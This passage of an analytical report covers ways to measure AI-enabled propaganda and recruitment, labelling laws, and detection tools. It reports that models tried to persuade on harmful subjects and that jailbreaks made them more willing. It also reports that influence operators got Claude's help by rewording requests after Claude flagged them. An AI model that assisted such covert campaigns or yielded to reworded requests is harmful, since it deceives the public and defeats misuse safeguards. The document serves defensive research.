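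When researchers do use human participants, they usually measure opinions. Before the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and others ran one of the largest such studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 19 language models argued for positions on hundreds of political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Chatbots that made more factual claims in conversation tended to be more persuasive but less accurate. As Olejnik notes, extra training allowed a small open model to match or beat GPT-4o in several settings, so a propagandist may not need the most advanced models.

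In the later petition experiments, the instruction to supply facts changed opinions most and increased signing least, which is a reason not to treat these opinion scores as a measure of mobilization. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* calls for standardized tests of persuasion risk. Such tests would make models easier to compare, but if every developer adopted one based on opinions, they could all overlook their models' ability to get people to act.

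The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model is willing to try to persuade someone. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which one model is told to persuade, a second plays the person it talks to, and a third judges whether the first tries to. The subjects range from harmless opinions to joining a terrorist group. Many models often tried to persuade even on harmful subjects, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, made them more willing.

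This test counts every attempt, regardless of quality. The result is still useful alongside a test of ability, because a model that reliably refuses gives a recruiter no uplift, however well it could write. It is less useful for judging requests that look innocent, because a recruiter can ask for a funny picture of a leech without revealing that he hopes it will encourage someone to set a digger on fire.

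### The Breakout Scale

Once a campaign is running, investigators can see its posts but often do not know what the people behind it want to achieve. In 2020 the investigator Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed ranking such operations by how far they spread and who reacts to them. The leech cartoon could move through all six of his categories:

1. **Category One:** The operation stays in one community on one platform. Residents share the cartoon in the valley's Facebook group.
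2. **Category Two:** It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform. The residents also send it round on WhatsApp.
3. **Category Three:** It reaches several communities on several platforms. Anglers and climate activists elsewhere share it on TikTok and X.
4. **Category Four:** It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it. A national newspaper prints the cartoon.
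5. **Category Five:** Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. A film star reposts the cartoon to millions of followers.
6. **Category Six:** It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. Parliament delays the scheme, or the cartoon urges people to burn the diggers.

None of the scale's categories depends on whether anyone believes the content, so investigators of influence operations already have a widely used measure that does not treat believability as success. Brookings, which published the scale, presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. Investigators can therefore apply it as soon as they find an operation, using public posts and news reports.

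AI companies use the scale in their threat reports about people they have banned for misuse. Nimmo joined OpenAI in 2024, and that May the company reported that five covert operations it had disrupted all ranked in Category Two or below. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, with matching X accounts and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic put the network in Category Two because most of the articles it identified drew little visible response from real people.

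A second case shows why raw view counts would be a poor substitute for the scale. A Turkish technology company ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia and used a dashboard to set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for another senior official, but Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no evidence that the operation had spread among real communities.

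Anthropic gave a higher rating, Category Four, to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Its content aired daily on the radio station Lengo Songo and also appeared on Telegram channels and in local news outlets. According to All Eyes On Wagner, the station was created and funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. A broadcast on such a station may reach many listeners, but it does not show that independent journalists found the story worth repeating. Category Four can therefore include both operations whose stories independent journalists chose to repeat and operations whose stories aired on a station like Lengo Songo.

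The scale is least suited to recruitment. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works for operations that need to go viral but less well for those that don't need wide exposure. Anthropic had already described a commercial operation, in April 2025, in which Claude wrote posts and decided when fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The company called for new ways to measure operations that build relationships and become part of a community. The new toolkit proposes considering individual conversations with AI and how far an operation has become part of a community.

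A group could use AI-generated jokes to draw ten people into one private chat and prepare them for an attack. Unless investigators saw an explicit call for violence, the operation would stay in Category One until the attack happened, then move to Category Six. A call for violence that nobody reads can immediately put even a hopeless operation in Category Six. The category also doesn't distinguish between one person acting and ten thousand, or show whether they would have acted without the operation.

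### Four measures of response

Four measures could fill some of these gaps. Each fits a different way in which openly artificial propaganda might work.

**Selectivity** shows how well a message separates receptive people from everyone else. It uses two quantities from Herley's model of scam emails, the share of receptive people who respond (tp) and the share of others who do (fp):

selectivity = tp ÷ fp

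In the reservoir example, 200 of 10,000 people were willing to chain themselves to a digger. The sober leaflet drew replies from 100 of those 200 and from 900 of the other 9,800, which gives a selectivity of about 5.4. The leech drew replies from 90 of the willing and 30 of the others, so its selectivity is 147. Multiplying the odds of willingness in the whole population by the selectivity gives the odds among those who reply. The odds were 1 to 49 before the campaign and 147 times higher, or 3 to 1, among people who replied to the leech.

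Selectivity ignores volume. A message that attracts one willing person and nobody else has infinite selectivity, but it would be useless for drawing a crowd. Selectivity is also hard to measure, because a researcher has to know how many willing people did not reply. The researcher could estimate this by offering the same task later to a random sample of those who did not reply.

**Mobilization uplift within the receptive group** is the difference AI makes to the share of receptive people who act. If 35 per cent of receptive people would join a protest after seeing the leech the organisers would otherwise have drawn by hand, and 40 per cent would join after seeing the AI-generated one, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

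Researchers would have to identify the receptive group before showing anyone the message, for example from earlier donations or a survey. If they counted people as receptive only when they replied, a message that drew replies from the tenth of the group who were already keenest would seem to have made people keen.

**Cost per recruit** is the total cost of making a message, distributing it and following up replies, divided by the number of people recruited. If each conversation takes two hours, the leaflet's 1,000 replies take the organisers 2,000 hours, or 20 hours for each willing person. The leech's 120 replies take 240 hours, or 2 hours and 40 minutes for each willing person. Organisers find ten more willing people with the leaflet than with the leech but spend 1,760 more hours, so each additional person takes 176 hours, far more than the leaflet's 20-hour average suggests.

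This measure would detect a change like the one at DCWeekly, where AI increased the number of articles without making each one more persuasive. It also avoids counting output as success. The French agency's thousands of articles were presumably cheap to produce, but its cost per recruit could have been very high, or impossible to calculate if it recruited nobody. To estimate uplift, a researcher would count only the additional recruits.

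**Change in share of public attention** measures agenda-setting. It expresses the earlier comparison of the two valleys as shares of all news articles or posts. If newspapers in each valley publish 500 articles a week, the 10 extra articles due to the leech raise the reservoir's share by 2 percentage points. Using shares instead of raw counts makes it clear that some other subject's share must have fallen, and the researcher can check which subject it was.

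### Two campaigns with a million viewers each

Two invented campaigns show how much the choice of measure can matter. Campaign A is a realistic fake video of a crime, and Campaign B is an openly artificial cartoon. A million people see each campaign once. Sixty per cent of viewers believe A, and it moves 100 people to act. Only 5 per cent believe B, but 600 of its 20,000 receptive viewers join the group behind it.

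| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who believe it | 600,000 | 50,000 |
| Viewers who act | 100 | 600 |
| Those who would have acted anyway | 0 | 500 |
| Additional people who act | 100 | 100 |

A scores twelve times higher than B on believability, but six times as many people acted after seeing B. If 500 of B's recruits would have joined without it, the two campaigns caused the same number of people to act. If 50 of the people who acted after seeing A would also have done so anyway, B is ahead again, by two to one. The ranking therefore depends on how many people would have acted without each campaign, which can't be determined from view counts, membership lists or surveys of belief.

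The table doesn't show that B worked without deception. All 600 of its recruits could have come from the 50,000 viewers who believed it, and the researcher would have to ask them to find out. It would also be wrong to treat the 600,000 people who believed A as unharmed because only 100 of them acted, since they may vote differently or distrust an innocent person for years. A believability score is still useful for assessing A, but it poorly predicts how many people either campaign will move to act.

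### Testing recruitment without recruiting anyone

Developers cannot ethically test these measures by recruiting people to violence. Even a fake extremist group that turned away every recruit could leave some of them more committed than before. Developers can instead test parts of the process on past data. For example, a charity could remove personal details from its old mailing list and have a model predict which supporters later volunteered. The charity already knows who did, so it could calculate the model's selectivity without contacting anyone. This would test whether the model can find receptive people, but not whether it can persuade them to act.

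Researchers would need to use harmless causes to test whether a model can move people to act. Petition signing is a real action, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that a chatbot can increase it. But signing takes seconds and carries little risk, and people who sign a petition for a children's charity may have nothing in common with people who would attack a mosque. Clicks can also overstate action. In the Facebook voting experiment, friends' pictures raised clicks on "I Voted" far more than they raised voting.

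Researchers could partly check this by asking participants to take progressively harder harmless steps: signing a petition, donating part of their payment, giving a telephone number and attending a meeting. If the same message does best at every step, that is some reason to expect it to do well at a harder one. If the ranking changes between the signature and the meeting, it would be reckless to use signatures to predict who will commit violence. Even a stable ranking would not show that people attend meetings and commit crimes for similar reasons.

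Measuring rare actions also requires very large samples. In Campaign B, 3 per cent of receptive viewers joined, compared with the 2.5 per cent who would have joined anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 17,000 receptive people who saw the campaign and 17,000 who did not. If they couldn't identify receptive people in advance and sampled the general public, they would be comparing joining rates of 0.06 and 0.05 per cent, and would need about 860,000 people in each group, too many for a developer to study before every release.

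An evaluation with human volunteers could look for larger effects in a smaller receptive group, or test people occasionally and use cheaper simulations in between. Evaluators would then need to check the simulations against the human results. Anthropic's near-maximum scores would mean more if the models that did best with simulated voters also got the most human volunteers to take a harmless step.

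After release, the necessary evidence is split among AI companies, social media platforms and the groups themselves. An AI company may see someone planning a campaign, but Anthropic says it can't see the operation once it goes live. A platform can see who reposts the campaign's content, while only the group may know who joined. Calculating cost per recruit or uplift would therefore require companies to share data about people's political activity, which creates a serious privacy risk. The Breakout Scale avoids this problem because it relies on public information.

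### Effective politics and misuse

Getting people who agree with you to act is ordinary politics. Trade unions, churches and parties do it, and the AI-generated animals of Taiwan's Bluebird protests supported a movement that openly opposed a law. If a developer trained its models to score low on mobilization, they would become worse at helping people organize a lawful march. A measure of effect therefore needs a separate test of misuse, based on who is mobilizing people, how covertly, and towards what act.

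Suppose that three versions of the leech campaign each bring out 300 people, 100 of whom would otherwise have stayed at home.

| Who runs the campaign | How openly | What people do | Is it misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the valley | Under their own names | Join a lawful march | No |
| A consultancy working for a rival developer | Through accounts posing as farmers | Join a lawful march | Yes, because it hides who is behind it |
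| Residents of the valley | Under their own names | Burn the diggers | Yes, because of the act |

All three campaigns have the same effect, and the three cartoons are equally believable. Selectivity and cost per recruit might be identical too. The measures show how much harm a campaign could do *if* it is misuse, and so how urgently someone should respond.

Existing definitions mostly focus on the covert kind. Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public debate with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, typically while hiding who is responsible. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* requires an operation to rely at least partly on covert activity, and *Online Influence Campaigns* concerns inauthentic manipulation by malicious actors. The consultancy's campaign fits all three definitions, but the residents' call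 to burn diggers arguably fits none, because the residents are open about who they are and what they want. A developer that checked only for influence operations could miss the residents' call.

The law is not always a good guide to which acts are harmful. If a government bans a peaceful protest, a rule against helping with illegal gatherings would make an AI company enforce the ban. Violence is easier to judge than a road blockade, a mass boycott of one shopkeeper, or an open campaign by a foreign embassy. People may disagree about whether those last three are harmful, and a mobilization score cannot resolve that disagreement.

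The wording of a request is also a poor guide to misuse, because people can change it. In the Central African operation, the actor used Claude to score radio staff partly on the political slant of their work. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the actor relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The company behind the Malaysian operation negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of its documents as political defamation, and it presented its platform as a defence against disinformation. In both cases the evidence of misuse came from the surrounding activity, including the fake accounts, the forged documents and the links to the people paying for the work. A test of single prompts would have shown Claude refusing some requests, but not that the actors got similar help by rewording them.

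## What detection and labels can and cannot do

Platforms and fact-checkers rarely know how many people a piece of propaganda has moved to act. They can more easily find out whether AI made it and tell viewers. Telling viewers is most useful against propaganda that depends on their not knowing that AI made it.

### What each tool can tell people

A classifier is a model trained on examples of real and AI-generated material. It scores each new item, and its operator flags everything above a chosen threshold. The score shows how closely the item resembles the AI output in the training data, so a classifier may miss output from a newer generator. When AI-generated items are rare, most flags can be wrong. At the error rates Livernoche and colleagues measured for their detector, if 1,000 of a million images were AI-generated, it would correctly flag 779 of them and wrongly flag about 8,000 real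 images.

A watermark is a pattern that a generator builds into its output, for example through tiny changes to pixels or a slight preference for certain words. People don't notice it, but matching software can find it. A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's generator made the item. A missing watermark means little, because the item could be real, come from a generator that adds no watermark, or have lost its watermark during editing.

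A signed provenance record accompanies a file and lists its origin and edits. *Insights from the Visual Generative AI and Propaganda Convening* (Kasra, 2024) describes an open standard for these records, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since. A valid signature can show that a photograph came from a newspaper's camera, but not whether the scene was staged. A screenshot of the photograph does not include the record.

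The labels that ordinary viewers see are based on what somebody has detected or declared, so they are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. None of these tools can establish whether Walmart is closing its Californian shops, or who paid for the video containing that claim.

### How the tools affect different kinds of propaganda

| | Classifiers and watermarks | Signed provenance | Visible AI labels |
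|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception about events** | Help find fakes that viewers can't recognize | Helps prove that real footage is real | Lower belief but may leave suspicion behind |
| **Deception about who is speaking** | May link accounts that use the same tools | Helps when a known source signs its work | Do not identify the speaker |
| **Filtering** | No effect unless a platform acts on the result | No effect | May help the recruiter |
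| **Coordination** | May expose fake supporters or wrongly accuse real ones | Little effect | Leave supporters' replies visible |
| **Agenda-setting** | May help a platform limit a flood of posts | Little effect | May start an argument that attracts more attention |

The entry on filtering follows from Herley's model. A fall in total replies doesn't prove that a label has hampered recruitment, because the label may mostly put off unsuitable people. In the earlier example, an organisation that sent a polished recruitment message lost 39,900 hours because nearly 50,000 unsuitable people replied. Suppose a platform adds an AI label that puts off one in six receptive people and nine in ten of everyone else. The organisation then hears from 500 receptive people and about 5,000 others. With two hours spent on each wasted conversation, it gains about 40,000 hours overall. If the label instead put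 off nine in ten people in both groups, the organisation would find only 60 recruits and still lose about 4,000 hours. These numbers are invented, and a recruiter who understood the advantage could add the label himself.

When propaganda helps people coordinate, it matters a lot whether the supporters are real. Farmers who see 300 replies from named neighbours under the leech cartoon learn how many others support it, and an AI label on the cartoon would not change that. But if a consultancy's software wrote 280 of those replies, exposing it would show that only 20 neighbours had responded, and many farmers might stay at home. A text classifier alone can't determine which supporters are real, because a real farmer may ask a chatbot for a joke and post it under his own name. A platform that deleted his reply as fake would make the opposition look smaller than it is.

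### Disclosure law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law that took effect six days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one grace period, which gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. That period is over, so all Article 50 duties now apply (as of 6 December 2026).

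Two of the duties matter most for propaganda. Companies that provide generators must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. People who make deepfakes for private, non-professional reasons and post them on social media do not have to label them.

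Much openly artificial propaganda needs no visible label. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) don't count a scene as a deepfake if it defies nature and has no potential to mislead, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The leech that drinks the valley dry would presumably be exempt too, although the company whose software drew it would still have to add the hidden mark. A realistic picture that mocks a politician by placing him in an invented scene counts as a deepfake. If the satire is evident, its maker can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the joke, but if the picture also serves to inform people, the standard labelling rule applies.

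Makers of a deepfake must consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see it, including children and older people. They do not have to consider people outside that audience who receive it from someone else. The rules may therefore not protect a pensioner who gets a realistic parody third-hand with its caption cut off. The rules also concern how content was made. The European Commission states that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. This protects anonymous satirists, but the marks also won't reveal a consultancy posing as farmers.

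The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require labels based on whether AI made the content. Users must declare AI-generated posts. Platforms must check files for hidden labels and tell viewers when content is, might be or is suspected of being AI-generated. The measures contain no exception for satire or impossible scenes, so a user who posted the leech would have to declare it.

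Hidden labels in China must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may give a user content without a visible label if it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. These records could help investigators trace a fake network, or help police find a satirist who drew an official as a leech. Satire and impersonation can be hard to separate. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes realistic voice clones of the businessman Lei Jun that complained about traffic jams and holiday schedules and drew more than 120 million views. Lei described such imitation as abuse, though some listeners probably took the clips as comedy.

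India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* quotes a definition that covers sound and pictures that appear real and are likely to pass for a real person or event. The leech would again fall outside that definition. It is less clear whether the rules cover realistic satire, because Mondaq's *India's New Deepfake Regulation* finds that the exclusions for routine editing and good-faith creation leave room for interpretation.

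Platforms in India must also remove material within three hours of an official request, according to Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. That leaves little time to decide whether a clip is a joke. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that officials use Section 79(3)(b) of India's Information Technology Act, the provision behind such requests, to force posts offline with little transparency or legal recourse. The shorter deadline can therefore increase a government's power over its critics.

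### Comparing labels, fact-checks and community notes

Platforms can label AI-generated pictures, or attach a fact-check or a community note, which is a correction written by other users. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) compared these three measures in an experiment with 1,018 Dutch adults in April 2025. Each participant saw a social media post with one of ten AI-generated pictures, such as the Frisian Islands under water or refugees camping in a public park. Some posts had no warning, and others had a warning attributed to AI, independent fact-checkers or other readers. Participants then rated the picture's credibility and their belief in the event it showed.

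| Average rating from 1 to 7 | No warning | AI label | Fact-check | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the picture | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Belief in the false event | 3.07 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.69 |

Weikmann and colleagues' conclusion that labels were ineffective overall is too strong. The differences among the four groups were not statistically significant, but all the averages moved in the expected direction. If the groups were of equal size, the community note lowered credibility by 0.39 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7. That interval overstates the certainty because the note was picked out afterwards for having the largest difference, but the experiment does not show that the note failed. The result for the AI label is compatible both with no effect and with the modest reductions in belief that Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues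 found.

The clearest result was for pictures about immigration, where the community note lowered belief in the false event from 3.31 to 2.56. The note also reduced credibility most among people hostile to immigration. Each additional point on a 7-point hostility scale was associated with 0.55 points more credibility without a warning, but only about 0.26 points more with the note. This pattern may not hold elsewhere. Weikmann and colleagues cite an American study of false text about COVID-19 in which community notes worked particularly badly for people on the right.

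All three warnings stated that AI had made the picture and that the claim was misleading. The experiment therefore tested the warning's source more than its type. A "Made with AI" notice that doesn't address the claim might have less effect. The researchers excluded pictures that people in a pilot study too easily recognized as fake, so the results provide little evidence about openly artificial propaganda.

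The wording of a warning label may affect what people do as well as what they believe. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, tested labels on 317 social media users in China. More concrete warnings reduced engagement with deepfake videos and increased people's intention to verify them. Less engagement could weaken coordination because supporters would see fewer responses to follow, but the experiment did not test whether the warnings kept anyone away from a protest.

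Viewers don't always accept a correct warning. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2026) describes an experiment with 292 people in the UK. How much they relied on a detection tool's correct verdict depended on how realistic the image looked and how confident they were. Warnings can also make people doubt accurate material. Weikmann and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which people became more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true.

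Participants in the Dutch experiment saw the note and the picture together, but outside the laboratory a note may appear after a post has spread. Bilva Chandra, who contributed to the expert meeting that Kasra organized, thinks community notes are too slow to limit the spread of viral misinformation.

### Where detection still matters

The simplest reason to keep detection is that it helps against fraud and impersonation. A man is much less likely to send his daughter bail money if he knows that the voice asking for it is a clone. But viewers can't be expected to do all the detecting themselves. According to Kasra, research by Sophie Nightingale found that people often identified AI-generated faces with only around 50 per cent accuracy, even after training.

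Labeling sexual images made without consent does not remedy the harm, because the images can humiliate the person shown even if every viewer knows they are fake. Chandra argues that provenance techniques do little for victims, since the harm occurs when somebody creates the image, but that provenance records could help police identify victims and support evidence. Bans and fast removal address the harm more directly. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, reports that the AI Omnibus prohibits AI systems designed to make such images or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026. India requires platforms to act within two hours on the most sensitive complaints.

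In disputes over evidence, proving that something is real can matter as much as spotting a fake. People could tell that the White House had altered its photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest because Kristi Noem had posted an unaltered version earlier. If the camera had digitally signed the original, whoever held it could have shown that it was unaltered, even if nobody had published it. A signature could also help a photographer whose genuine picture a politician dismissed as AI-generated.

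Detection can also help investigators trace openly artificial propaganda that deceives nobody. The watermarks that FactLink found on clips attacking Taiwan's recall campaigners pointed to Chinese AI tools. Investigators would still need account records, payment records or a developer's logs to identify the people who used those tools.

### Alternatives to judging the content

Defenders who focus on mobilization look at the accounts that spread propaganda, the people who respond to it, and how they find one another. They can act on these without deciding whether a picture is believable, but doing so risks interfering with lawful politics.

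Platforms can remove networks of accounts that pose as independent people. This directly addresses the false impression that many neighbours support a cause, but the evidence that it reduces mobilization is weak. The removal of more than 700 YouTube accounts that Governor Newsom's office reported is evidence of enforcement, but it doesn't show what viewers would have done had the accounts stayed up. Explosive Media's Lego-style videos remained available on X after YouTube removed its channel. Removal can also silence genuine campaigners, because farmers who agree to post the leech cartoon at the same hour may look like a consultancy's fake accounts. A rule against false identities is safer than one against simultaneous posting, but enforcing it may require people to reveal their identities to a platform, which could endanger dissidents.

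Platforms can also stop paying for or recommending certain material. This should work best against people who make propaganda for money or rely on recommendations to reach strangers. DiResta and Goldstein found that Facebook recommended AI-generated images to people who didn't follow the pages that posted them, so a platform has some power to shrink that audience. A government or a committed extremist can do without the payments, and members of a private chat don't need recommendations. These findings also don't show how many fewer people would join a movement if platforms changed their policies.

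Broad limits on political recommendations also affect peaceful movements. Taiwan's Bluebird protesters chose the name, a pun, partly to get past Meta's restriction, and nobody knows how many more people would have come without the restriction. Limiting accounts that mass-produce misleading videos would affect less political speech than limiting political content in general. An honest satirist could still lose his income if the platform mistook his work for deception.

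There is better evidence that news organisations' choices affect public attention. The experiments by King, Schneer and White showed that even a few outlets, most of them small, can increase discussion of a subject. If journalists gave an AI-generated stunt less space, people would probably discuss it less. But the experiments concerned ordinary policy subjects and did not test restraint in covering propaganda. An outlet could also report the policy behind a video without making the animation the story. Voluntary restraint does not legally ban speech, but it can deprive voters of relevant information. A president's video of himself dumping excrement on protesters may reveal something about his attitude to dissent, and editors who ignored every such video might protect him from criticism.

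Work with people at risk of recruitment would address their ties to a group rather than the picture that first attracted them. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. In the Facebook voting experiment, friends' pictures increased turnout when a plain message did not, which suggests that people close to a potential recruit may have more influence than a label. But encouraging someone to vote is much easier than persuading them to leave an extremist group. A programme with more willing applicants than places could allocate the places by lottery, then compare how many of those admitted and those turned away stayed involved in extremism. Without this comparison, its organisers might take credit for people who would have left anyway.

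Somebody also has to decide who is at risk. If teachers report pupils for sharing an offensive cartoon, families may learn to keep lawful opinions to themselves. A confidential service that people choose to use avoids much of this problem, although it may miss the most committed people. Referrals based on threats or attempts to obtain weapons would interfere with less speech than referrals based on political views.

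AI developers can find misuse that isn't apparent from individual prompts by looking for patterns across repeated requests, as Anthropic's investigations of the Malaysian and Central African operations show. Those investigations don't show how much activity this prevents. Olejnik's experiments with small models suggest that a banned operator could continue by running one on an ordinary computer.

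Such monitoring gives a company a detailed view of its users' politics. A lawful political party that asks for hundreds of versions of a leaflet may resemble a covert operation, and a government could demand the logs of people who mocked it. Developers can reduce these risks by looking for false identities or plans for violence instead of particular opinions, deleting records they no longer need, and giving wrongly banned users a way to appeal.
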